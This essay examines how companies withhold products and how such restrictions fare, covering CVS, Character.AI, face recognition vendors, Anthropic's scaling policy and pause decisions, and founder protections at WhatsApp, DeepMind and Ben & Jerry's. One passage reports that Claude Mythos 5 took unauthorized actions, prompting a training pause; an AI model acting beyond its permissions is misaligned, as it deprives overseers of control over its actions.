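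Smokers did not organize a boycott after CVS stopped selling cigarettes, perhaps because they could buy them at the nearest gas station and still collect their prescriptions from CVS. Smith & Wesson's customers could easily replace everything the company sold, and they punished it by buying from competitors.

CVS also had to please other customers, the employers and insurers whose drug benefits its Caremark division manages. Merlo argued that selling cigarettes made it harder to form partnerships with hospitals and doctors. The company renamed itself CVS Health in 2014 and bought the health insurer Aetna in 2018 for about $69 billion. Its revenue rose to $153 billion in 2015, although losing tobacco hurt sales in the front of its stores. The growth came mostly from the pharmacy and drug-benefit businesses, so it doesn't prove that giving up cigarettes paid for itself, but it does mean that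 CVS could afford the loss. Merlo remained chief executive until 2021, and CVS kept the ban after he left.

In 2017 Jennifer Polinski and colleagues, all at CVS Health, published a study in the *American Journal of Public Health* of what smokers did after CVS stopped selling cigarettes. Using household purchase records, they found that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely than other smoking households to stop buying them. They also found that cigarette sales fell by about an extra 1 percent over eight months, or some 95 million packs, in states where CVS had a large share of the pharmacy market, compared with states where it had no stores.

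CVS had an obvious interest in the result, and a household that stops recording cigarette purchases may still smoke. But the findings are plausible, since some people buy cigarettes on impulse when they see them behind the counter. Even a small effect matters, because CVS gave up very little to achieve it.

### Character.AI and the cost of being sued

Lawsuits can make a group of customers too expensive to keep. Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, and it became popular with teenagers. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left for Google in August 2024 under a licensing deal, so other executives had to respond.

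At first the company tried to make the product safer without turning teenagers away. It introduced a separate model for under-18s in December 2024 and activity reports for parents in March 2025. Then the legal risk grew. In May a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In September more families sued, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots made by Character.AI and six other companies.

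On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day. Afterwards, they could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. Karandeep Anand, who had become chief executive that summer, expected the change to lose the company some teenage users. The company said minors made up less than 10 percent of its users, but that figure relied largely on the ages people gave when signing up. Teenagers could avoid the restriction by lying about their age, so the company also introduced new age checks.

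In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. That month Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI over harm to children. The limits the company had placed on teenagers' use since November did not protect it from claims about earlier events.

Lawsuits had also pushed Shultz to negotiate. But gun makers had a large, organized group of customers who could win elections, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry broad immunity from suits over crimes committed with its products. After that, Smith & Wesson had much less to fear from courts but still had to please its customers. Character.AI's teenage users could complain online, but they couldn't vote, and most brought in little money. Their parents could sue, and Congress had given chatbot companies no comparable immunity.

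## When rivals sell what one company withholds

When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers, they could switch to another company's chatbot the same evening. Displacement is the share of the sales a company gives up that goes to rivals instead. When it is high, a restriction can be very expensive for the company and change little for anyone else.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a firm has 40 percent of a market in which customers buy 100 units a year. It withdraws, and rivals make 80 percent of its former sales, or 32 units. Total sales fall from 100 to 92. The firm has given up its entire business in that market, and the market has shrunk by only 8 percent. In general:

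fall in total sales = market share × (1 − displacement)

Harm may fall by less than sales do, or rise, because rivals may sell a more dangerous version. If each of the firm's sales does one unit of harm and each of its rivals' sales does h units, total harm is 40 + 60h before the withdrawal and 92h after it. Withdrawing therefore helps only if h is below 1.25. The break-even value of h is always 1 divided by the displacement. If rivals make only half of the lost sales, the withdrawal increases harm only if their product is more than twice as harmful. An executive who argues that someone worse will sell the product anyway therefore needs evidence of how many sales rivals would pick up and how much worse their product is.

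This calculation assumes that nobody else changes course. If a rival with 30 percent of the market copies the restriction, the two firms together withhold 70 units. The remaining sellers, who used to sell 30 units, would have to sell 86 to keep displacement at 80 percent, and they may not have the staff or factories to do it. A law that binds every seller can cut displacement almost to zero, apart from illegal sales. But a firm that leaves a market gives up the revenue and expertise that made rivals and legislators listen to it, so it may no longer be able to bring about either change.

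If rivals need six months to build what one company is withholding, the restriction also delays customers' access by six months, even if the rivals eventually make every sale.

### Face recognition

Four of the largest American technology companies limited their sales of face recognition between 2018 and 2020. Kairos had taken a similar position a few months before the first of them.

| Company | Date | What it withheld | From whom |
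|---|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2018 | A general-purpose face-recognition service | All cloud customers |
| IBM | June 8, 2020 | General-purpose face recognition and analysis software | All customers |
| Amazon | June 10, 2020 | Its face-matching service, Rekognition, for one year | Police |
| Microsoft | June 11, 2020 | Face-recognition software, until a national law governs it | US police departments |

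Three of the announcements came within four days, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The companies may have copied one another, but all three were also reacting to the same protests, and researchers had been publishing evidence for two years that such software made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces.

Microsoft has kept its restriction and extended it. In 2022 it began requiring all customers to apply for access to its face-recognition service, and it withdrew features that guessed a person's emotions, age or gender. In 2024 it also barred US police departments from doing face recognition with the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud. More than five years after the announcement, Congress had not passed the law that would end the restriction.

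Amazon made its one-year moratorium indefinite in 2021, but it covers only police use of the face-comparison feature in criminal investigations, and Amazon's terms exempt searches for missing people. In January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images and video. Amazon replied that Rekognition has many features that don't compare faces, and that nothing on the list breached the moratorium.

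IBM's restriction depended on the term "general-purpose." In 2023 it signed a contract of about £55 million to build a biometrics system with face matching for Britain's Home Office. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system was not general-purpose and would not serve mass surveillance. A reader of the 2020 letter, written during an argument about policing, would probably not have expected IBM to supply face matching to an interior ministry three years later.

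Google still sells software that finds faces in a picture without identifying them. In 2019 it made an exception and offered celebrity recognition to vetted media companies. In February 2025 it deleted a broader promise from its AI principles not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms. The deletion removed one of the public reasons for not having a face-recognition service, though it did not itself open one.

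Specialist firms such as NEC, Idemia and Rank One supplied much of the American police market before 2020 and continued to afterwards. Amazon had few known police customers, and one of them, Orlando, had already abandoned its trial. Amazon's market share was so close to zero that its withdrawal would have reduced police use very little even if no rival had replaced its sales. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs copied from the internet, grew most visibly. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches, and the company later put the total at two million. None of the four larger companies had offered police a search like that, so Clearview was not simply filling the gap they left.

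Some places did pass laws, though the companies' restrictions weren't the main cause. San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in May 2019, a year before the companies' June 2020 announcements, and other cities copied the ban. In March 2020, Washington State passed a law that allowed police to use the technology under conditions. Microsoft supported the law, and the state senator who sponsored it was a Microsoft employee. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed it as too weak. Microsoft was still willing to sell to police then, so the case fits the worry that a company has more influence over a law while it remains in the market. It also shows why critics might not want the company to have that influence.

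### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies face a harder version of the problem, because they may have to hold back their main product. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then rules for catastrophic risks from its models. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

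Anthropic loosened some details. The October 2024 revision replaced specific test procedures with more general requirements and lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025 Anthropic dropped the requirement that its next security standard protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated that standard the same month. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which made theft by a few skilled employees less important. The argument is reasonable, but easing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

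Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that risk was low, but longer studies were ambiguous and newer models appeared before they finished. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
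- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible."

Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

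The new policy replaces the promise by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as binding. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve them if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing.

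### The conditions tied to rivals

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still contains a few conditional promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which at first meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The table shows what happens in each situation, including one the appendix does not cover.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
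|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until it matches or exceeds their precautions |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | No, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
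| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless or its precautions are unknown | No |

The last situation is the one Anthropic expected when it rewrote the policy. Evidence is also hard to get, because a company rarely knows what its competitors have trained in private. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often have to rely on judgment.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company may pause even when the appendix doesn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the trust more say over outside reviews. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, requiring more capability from the model but less harm from the weapon. A model used to qualify if it could significantly help a capable team make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace scarce world-class experts, but the weapon need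 only be about as harmful as the pandemic.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, narrowed the definition of AI-driven research. The threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing, even if progress would be far slower without them. The policy also restricted who is entitled to see the full risk reports, from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on December 2, 2026.

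The research threshold determines which models count as highly capable. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. The first promise in the appendix covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop," so half of the promise's condition may already be met. The other half requires clear evidence that no rival is close, which almost certainly does not exist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that leading American AI companies are usually only months apart, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

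### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics say that Anthropic abandoned a commitment once keeping it looked expensive. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in remarks to Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling regulation and so had created the race they now used as an excuse, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research and influence policy.

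The policy's text suggests that Anthropic did not breach it. The company withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, changing the policy before it reached the levels whose safeguards it doubted it could build. It had also always called the policy a living document. That is little comfort to an employee who joined because of the promise, or to a legislator who thought the company had bound itself.

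The critics have a stronger argument about cost. By Anthropic's own account, the safeguards it had already adopted came at reasonable cost, and it kept them. It dropped the promise for later levels, where the safeguards might prove impossible without help from others. But the old policy required the company to stop if it could not build adequate safeguards. Anthropic's third reason explains why a pause might last a long time, but not why pausing would be wrong. The case against pausing depends on what rivals would do in the meantime.

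The policy is making a prediction here. Its introduction says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen," and it doesn't estimate displacement or how much more dangerous rivals' models would be. The announcement credits the original policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union. If those rivals are nearly as careful as Anthropic, a pause by Anthropic alone would do little harm. Defenders can answer that publishing a framework demands little of a company compared with a long pause, and that the laws require companies to publish their plans rather than to stop. They can also point to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every lab to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, according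 to Lawfare.

The earlier promise was also not quite as unconditional as both sides now suggest. Version 3.0 made a general rule of an exception that was already in a footnote to the October 2024 version. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic publicly acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

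OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar exception, which lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. The clause takes effect only after a rival has released such a system, whereas Anthropic removed its general promise because it expected rivals to behave badly. But if every company used such a clause to be only slightly safer than the most careless developer, that developer would set the standard for all of them.

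Anthropic and OpenAI both now say they want everyone to slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted Anthropic's sincerity and told Scientific American he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

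### What Anthropic says it has held back

Anthropic's delays give some evidence of what happens when one company withholds a technology that its rivals sell, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic itself. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, by its own account because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the race anyway. By the time Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, ChatGPT had become the chatbot most people knew. Anthropic was also a small company with little computing power, so it might have struggled to serve a mass audience even if it had released Claude first.

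In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese developers already offered capable models, so for everyday work, much of the lost use probably moved to those. The restriction may do more to keep Anthropic's best models out of Chinese hands than to reduce how much AI those companies use.

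Anthropic's delay of Mythos, a class of Claude models with strong hacking abilities, may have hurt the company more than any other delay. Amodei described it in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had accused Anthropic of only wanting to win the race to superintelligence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had trained the model by February 2026 but gave it only to a few partners, for cyber defence work, until safeguards were ready in June. Amodei said the wait gave other companies time to prepare for AI-driven attacks. If leading labs are usually only a few months apart, the wait could also have used up most of Anthropic's lead.

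Calvin's list included enormous purchases of computing power and changes to safety commitments, so the two men were partly describing different decisions by the same company. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI labs closely, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage. He adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that at other times it doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions in ways that are hard to see.

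Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own. Each company had problems with its own models, so neither was simply copying the other. But two leading labs slowed down within a few months of each other, which people who argue against a lone pause had treated as unlikely.

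On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and the models' behaviour. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading can't show what the delay will cost, but investors evidently did not expect it to ruin the company.

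Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei wants a law that would require every leading developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Until then, Anthropic's competitors can use those two weeks to catch up.

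## What happens to restrictions when the company is bought

A buyer gets control of the company, and the directors it elects can lift any restriction the founders left behind. Founders who want to keep those restrictions have to bargain before they sign, while the buyer still wants something from them. They can ask for a covenant, a separate board, or shares that depend on the buyer keeping its word.

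A covenant is the simplest of these restrictions to write and the hardest to enforce. In most mergers, the buyer makes its promises to the company it is buying. Once the deal closes, the buyer owns that company, so the only party entitled to sue over a broken promise is the buyer's own subsidiary. The former stockholders have been paid and usually have no further rights under the contract. A careful founder can add terms that let a named outsider sue and require the buyer to pay the outsider's lawyers. Damages are little use, because nobody can say how much a founder loses when the buyer supplies a customer the founder would have refused, so the outsider needs a court order that stops the sale.

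A separate board is a set of directors whom the buyer agrees not to replace, usually with a veto over certain decisions. They can object as soon as a problem arises, without going to court. But the buyer normally sets the budget and hires the chief executive, so the directors rely on the buyer for staff, information and often their own pay. The contract also has to say who pays the legal costs if they sue.

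The last arrangement ties the buyer's promise to the founder's own payment. Buyers often pay partly in shares that vest, meaning the founder comes to own them over several years of continued work. The contract can make all the remaining shares vest at once if the buyer breaks its promise. The founder has to enforce this clause and pay for the lawyers, which someone who has just become a billionaire can easily afford. The buyer still runs the product and its budget in the meantime.

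The protection also shrinks every month. If shares worth V vest evenly over T years, the amount at stake after t years is:

V × (1 − t/T)

If the founder's shares vest over four years, three-quarters of the buyer's penalty for breaking the promise is gone after three years, and all of it after four. Even the value of the unvested shares overstates the buyer's risk, since the buyer would have handed over the same shares anyway if the founder had stayed. Breaking the promise only gives the founder the shares sooner and lets them leave early, while the users whom the restriction protected get nothing.

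### WhatsApp and advertising

Jan Koum and Brian Acton, two former Yahoo engineers, started the messaging service WhatsApp in 2009 and refused to carry advertising. They found ads annoying and objected to collecting the personal data that advertisers want. Koum had grown up in Soviet Ukraine, where people assumed that the state listened to their phone calls. Instead of selling ads, WhatsApp charged some users $1 a year. Acton later told a Stanford audience that a billion users would have brought in $1 billion a year, but that Google and Facebook wanted "multibillions" (Fortune, 2019).

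Facebook announced in February 2014 that it would buy the company for $19 billion, mostly in its own shares. Those shares rose before the deal closed in October, raising the price to about $22 billion. Acton said at Stanford that he had investors to consider and owned only a minority stake, so he "didn't have the full clout to say no." Koum joined Facebook's board and assured users that no ads would interrupt their conversations.

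A vesting clause protected WhatsApp's founders. Acton told Forbes that they could claim all their remaining shares if Facebook began "implementing monetization initiatives" without their consent. No published term let them veto advertising.

Facebook's first reversal concerned user data. During the merger review, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve the ads they saw there. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million the next year for giving misleading information. The fine was about half a percent of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp, and it did not undo the merger.

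Facebook also wanted to put targeted ads in Status, the app's feature for posting updates that disappear after a day, according to PhoneArena's *What led WhatsApp's co-founder to leave Facebook last year*. Acton suggested charging people a tiny fee for each message beyond a free allowance. He said Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's second-in-command, replied that this would not scale. In the interview that Sophos quotes, he recalled thinking, "It's better if I get out of your way." He left in September 2017, about a year before his last shares were due to vest.

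Acton tried to invoke the clause when he left. Facebook's lawyers answered that the company was only exploring advertising and had not implemented any. He decided not to fight and gave up about $850 million. Forbes India's *Seller's Remorse* (2018) called this "perhaps the most expensive moral stand in history." Acton bore the whole expense, while Facebook kept shares it would otherwise have had to give him. This was possible because the clause took effect only when ads appeared, so it did not protect a founder who resigned over the plan to introduce them. Acton did not blame Facebook much. "I sold my users' privacy to a larger benefit," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *WhatsApp Co-Founder Talks Selling 'Users' Privacy' to Facebook*.

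Koum announced his own departure in April 2018, reportedly after arguments over data and encryption. That October, when the founders' vesting period was ending, WhatsApp's new head confirmed that ads would come to Status, though the timing may be a coincidence. Facebook shelved the plan in early 2020, and WhatsApp made money by charging businesses to message their customers. Ads did not arrive in the app until the summer of 2025, according to Faster Than Normal, a website that profiles founders. Meta, as Facebook is now called, put them in the tab that holds Status and kept them out of people's chats.

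The ban on ads outlasted Koum's influence by seven years. This is weak evidence that the clause worked, because by then it had nothing left to pay out. Much of the delay was probably ordinary business caution, since Meta had another way to earn money from WhatsApp and good reason to worry about annoying its users.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article by Hal Hodson in the magazine 1843. Peter Thiel had supplied £1.4 million of an early £2 million investment, and he and the other early backers earned a 5,000 percent return.

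When they sold DeepMind to Google, the founders asked for two things besides money. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that the deal barred Google from using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. In *Supremacy* (2024), a book about DeepMind and OpenAI, Parmy Olson writes that the founders turned Facebook down partly because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept such a board. Nobody has published the contract, so outsiders do not know who could enforce either promise.

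Accounts of the board differ. Olson describes a single meeting, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk was a member, and a few months later he helped found and back OpenAI, a new competitor to DeepMind. *DeepMind and Google* describes a signed agreement that would put an ethics board in charge of any artificial general intelligence (a system as capable as people at most mental tasks) that DeepMind built. A source told Hodson that all three founders sat on that board. These may have been two different bodies. Google never named the members of either, and there is no public record of either making a decision.

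The founders spent years seeking a better arrangement with Google. Google's 2015 reorganization under a new parent company, Alphabet, seemed to give them a chance, because DeepMind could become a separate company within the group. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that later proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure normally used by nonprofits. The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had invested.

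Google had the stronger position because DeepMind could not cover its own costs. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. The founders could threaten to leave and take researchers with them, but they would have had to give up the laboratory, its computers and the rights to everything it had made.

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. The founders had wanted a body that could overrule Google. Instead, an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, as Fudzilla (2021) reported. Suleyman, who had moved from DeepMind to Google, was already a member, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join.

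Hassabis's influence still grew. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of both. In August 2026 he gave up the chief executive's title to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Suleyman left Google in 2022, started another AI company and has led Microsoft's consumer AI business or its model development since 2024.

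The military restriction outlasted the first ethics board, but the 2023 merger made it hard to apply. The promise covered technology from one London laboratory, which was now building the Gemini models for all of Google. In February 2025 Hassabis co-signed the post that accompanied Google's removal of its company-wide pledge on weapons. That December the US Defense Department began offering Gemini to its staff. In practice, the restriction no longer limited what Google sold, but whether Google broke its 2014 promise depends on wording that only the parties have seen.

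### The board that Ben & Jerry's kept

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's got far more in writing. By 2000 it was a listed company with several potential buyers. Its board rejected a buyout backed by one founder, Ben Cohen, and by Anita Roddick of the Body Shop, as The Independent reported, and accepted $326 million from Unilever, a consumer goods company. Page and Katz (2012) argue in a law review article that the law did not compel the directors to sell, though people who run businesses with a social purpose often describe this as a forced sale. The company had successfully lobbied for a 1998 Vermont law that let directors consider more than stockholders' wealth.

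Cohen attached the merger agreement to a later court filing, and it shows how the parties divided the company. Cohen (2022), in *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, reproduces its terms:

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Seven of the 11 board seats | The independent directors, who chose their own successors |
| Two more seats | Meadowbrook Lane, a socially minded investment group |
| Removing an independent director | Unilever, but only if most of the independent directors asked in writing |
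| New products, recipes, marketing and licensing of the name | The chief executive, subject to the board's veto |
| Hiring and firing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board |
| The annual business plan | Unilever, if the sides could not agree |
| Other financial and operational matters | Unilever |

On paper, the independent directors controlled the Ben & Jerry's board, although Unilever owned every share. They could veto the chief executive's actions if a majority of them reasonably thought those actions were inconsistent with the "essential integrity" of the brand. Unilever also had to give at least $1.1 million a year, adjusted for inflation and sales, to charities that included the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. After ten years, Unilever could stop if it no longer found the foundation's activities "reasonably acceptable".

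The company also considered enforcement. According to Clark (2000), in *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact*, a spokesman said two directors would be able to sue Unilever at Unilever's expense. Unilever's chief American lawyer on the deal later said the board would last forever: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

That remark appears in the *Verified Complaint* (2022) filed by Ben & Jerry's, which gives the board's side of what followed. In 2008 the chief executive, a Unilever appointee, proposed closing the company's first factory, in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected and Unilever dropped the plan. The directors also got genetically modified ingredients out of the ice cream by 2014. The two sides mostly got along for about twenty years, partly because the brand's activism appealed to many of its customers.

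### Sales in the West Bank

The Ben & Jerry's board began receiving complaints in 2013 about the sale of the company's ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. It set up a committee in 2018 and sent a delegation, including the chief executive, in 2019. In May 2021 it decided that these sales were inconsistent with the brand's values. Ben & Jerry's says the vote was unanimous and included Unilever's appointee. That July the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which ran until the end of 2022.

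Unilever at first acknowledged the board's right to make the decision. Then several American states with laws against boycotting Israel sold Unilever shares or stopped buying them, the licensee sued, and some investors complained. Ice cream sales in the West Bank were a trivial part of Unilever's revenue, but the company faced a backlash over a restriction it had not chosen.

On June 29, 2022, Unilever announced that it had transferred the Israeli rights to Ben & Jerry's to the licensee, who could sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. According to the board, Unilever gave the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, six days' notice and would not show her the contract. The board's veto covered licensing "by the CEO," but Unilever had made this deal itself. Unilever argued that its responsibility for financial and operational matters allowed it to do so.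 The board cited another clause, which barred Unilever from stopping Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations under the agreement. The board seems to have had the better argument, since a veto over licences does little if the owner can sign them instead, but no court decided the point.

The directors voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. In August a judge refused to block the transfer while the case went on. He thought the predicted harm to the brand was too speculative, even though the agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage. The board also complained that Unilever had frozen the directors' pay. The two sides settled in December, and the transfer stood. The old licence would have run until the end of that month anyway, so the restriction did not prevent any sales.

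### How the owner replaced the directors

Despite the 2022 settlement, Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements on Gaza. It later expanded the complaint to cover planned criticism of Donald Trump and the removal of a chief executive who had supported the company's activism. It also alleged that Unilever still owed two payments under the settlement, $2 million for Palestinian almond growers and $2.5 million for the company. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

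Jerry Greenfield, the other founder, resigned in protest in September 2025 after 47 years. That December, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's new owner. Magnum then forced out three directors, including Mittal, by retroactively applying a nine-year limit on service. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members had gone by late January, and that the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever.

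Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), a court filing, cites the clause that forbids the owner to remove an independent director unless most of the independent directors request it. Magnum says it removed nobody improperly and, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*, argues that the directors had become "ineligible," some through length of service and others through alleged misconduct. The agreement does bar ineligible people from the board and requires directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct. The question is whether an owner may create new grounds for ineligibility 25 years later.

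In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names. The spokesman in 2000 had not said which two directors could sue at Unilever's expense. Meadowbrook appointed exactly two, so the right may have been theirs and never have belonged to the directors in this case.

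Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the foundation. The new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, free speech and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen said the company had added them improperly. A spokeswoman said the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Under that agreement, sitting independent directors fill vacancies in their own group, which works only if some of them remain.

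In a September filing, Magnum also accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called this intimidation over her support for Palestinian rights and said that Unilever executives had once dismissed the same allegations as slander, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation.

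The foundation says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum disputes this and said in July that it was "firmly committed" to paying (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Cohen wants Magnum to sell the brand to friendly investors and has threatened a boycott of its other ice creams. He has no formal role but still has breakfast with the chief executive, Jochanan Senf, every six to eight weeks. None of this has visibly hurt the business, where sales grew 9 percent in the first nine months of the year (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

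### Why contractual rights were not enough

| Promise or restriction | Began | Ended | Lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ads in WhatsApp, after the sale | 2014 | 2025 | 11 years | Meta introduced them |
| DeepMind's outside ethics board | 2014 | 2015, by Olson's account | Over a year | It stopped meeting |
| No military use of DeepMind's technology | 2014 | 2025 | Almost 12 years | Google supplied Gemini to the Defense Department |
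| Ben & Jerry's self-selecting board | 2000 | 2026 | 25 years | Retroactive term limits |
| No ice cream sales in the West Bank | 2021 | 2022 | 13 months | Unilever transferred the rights |

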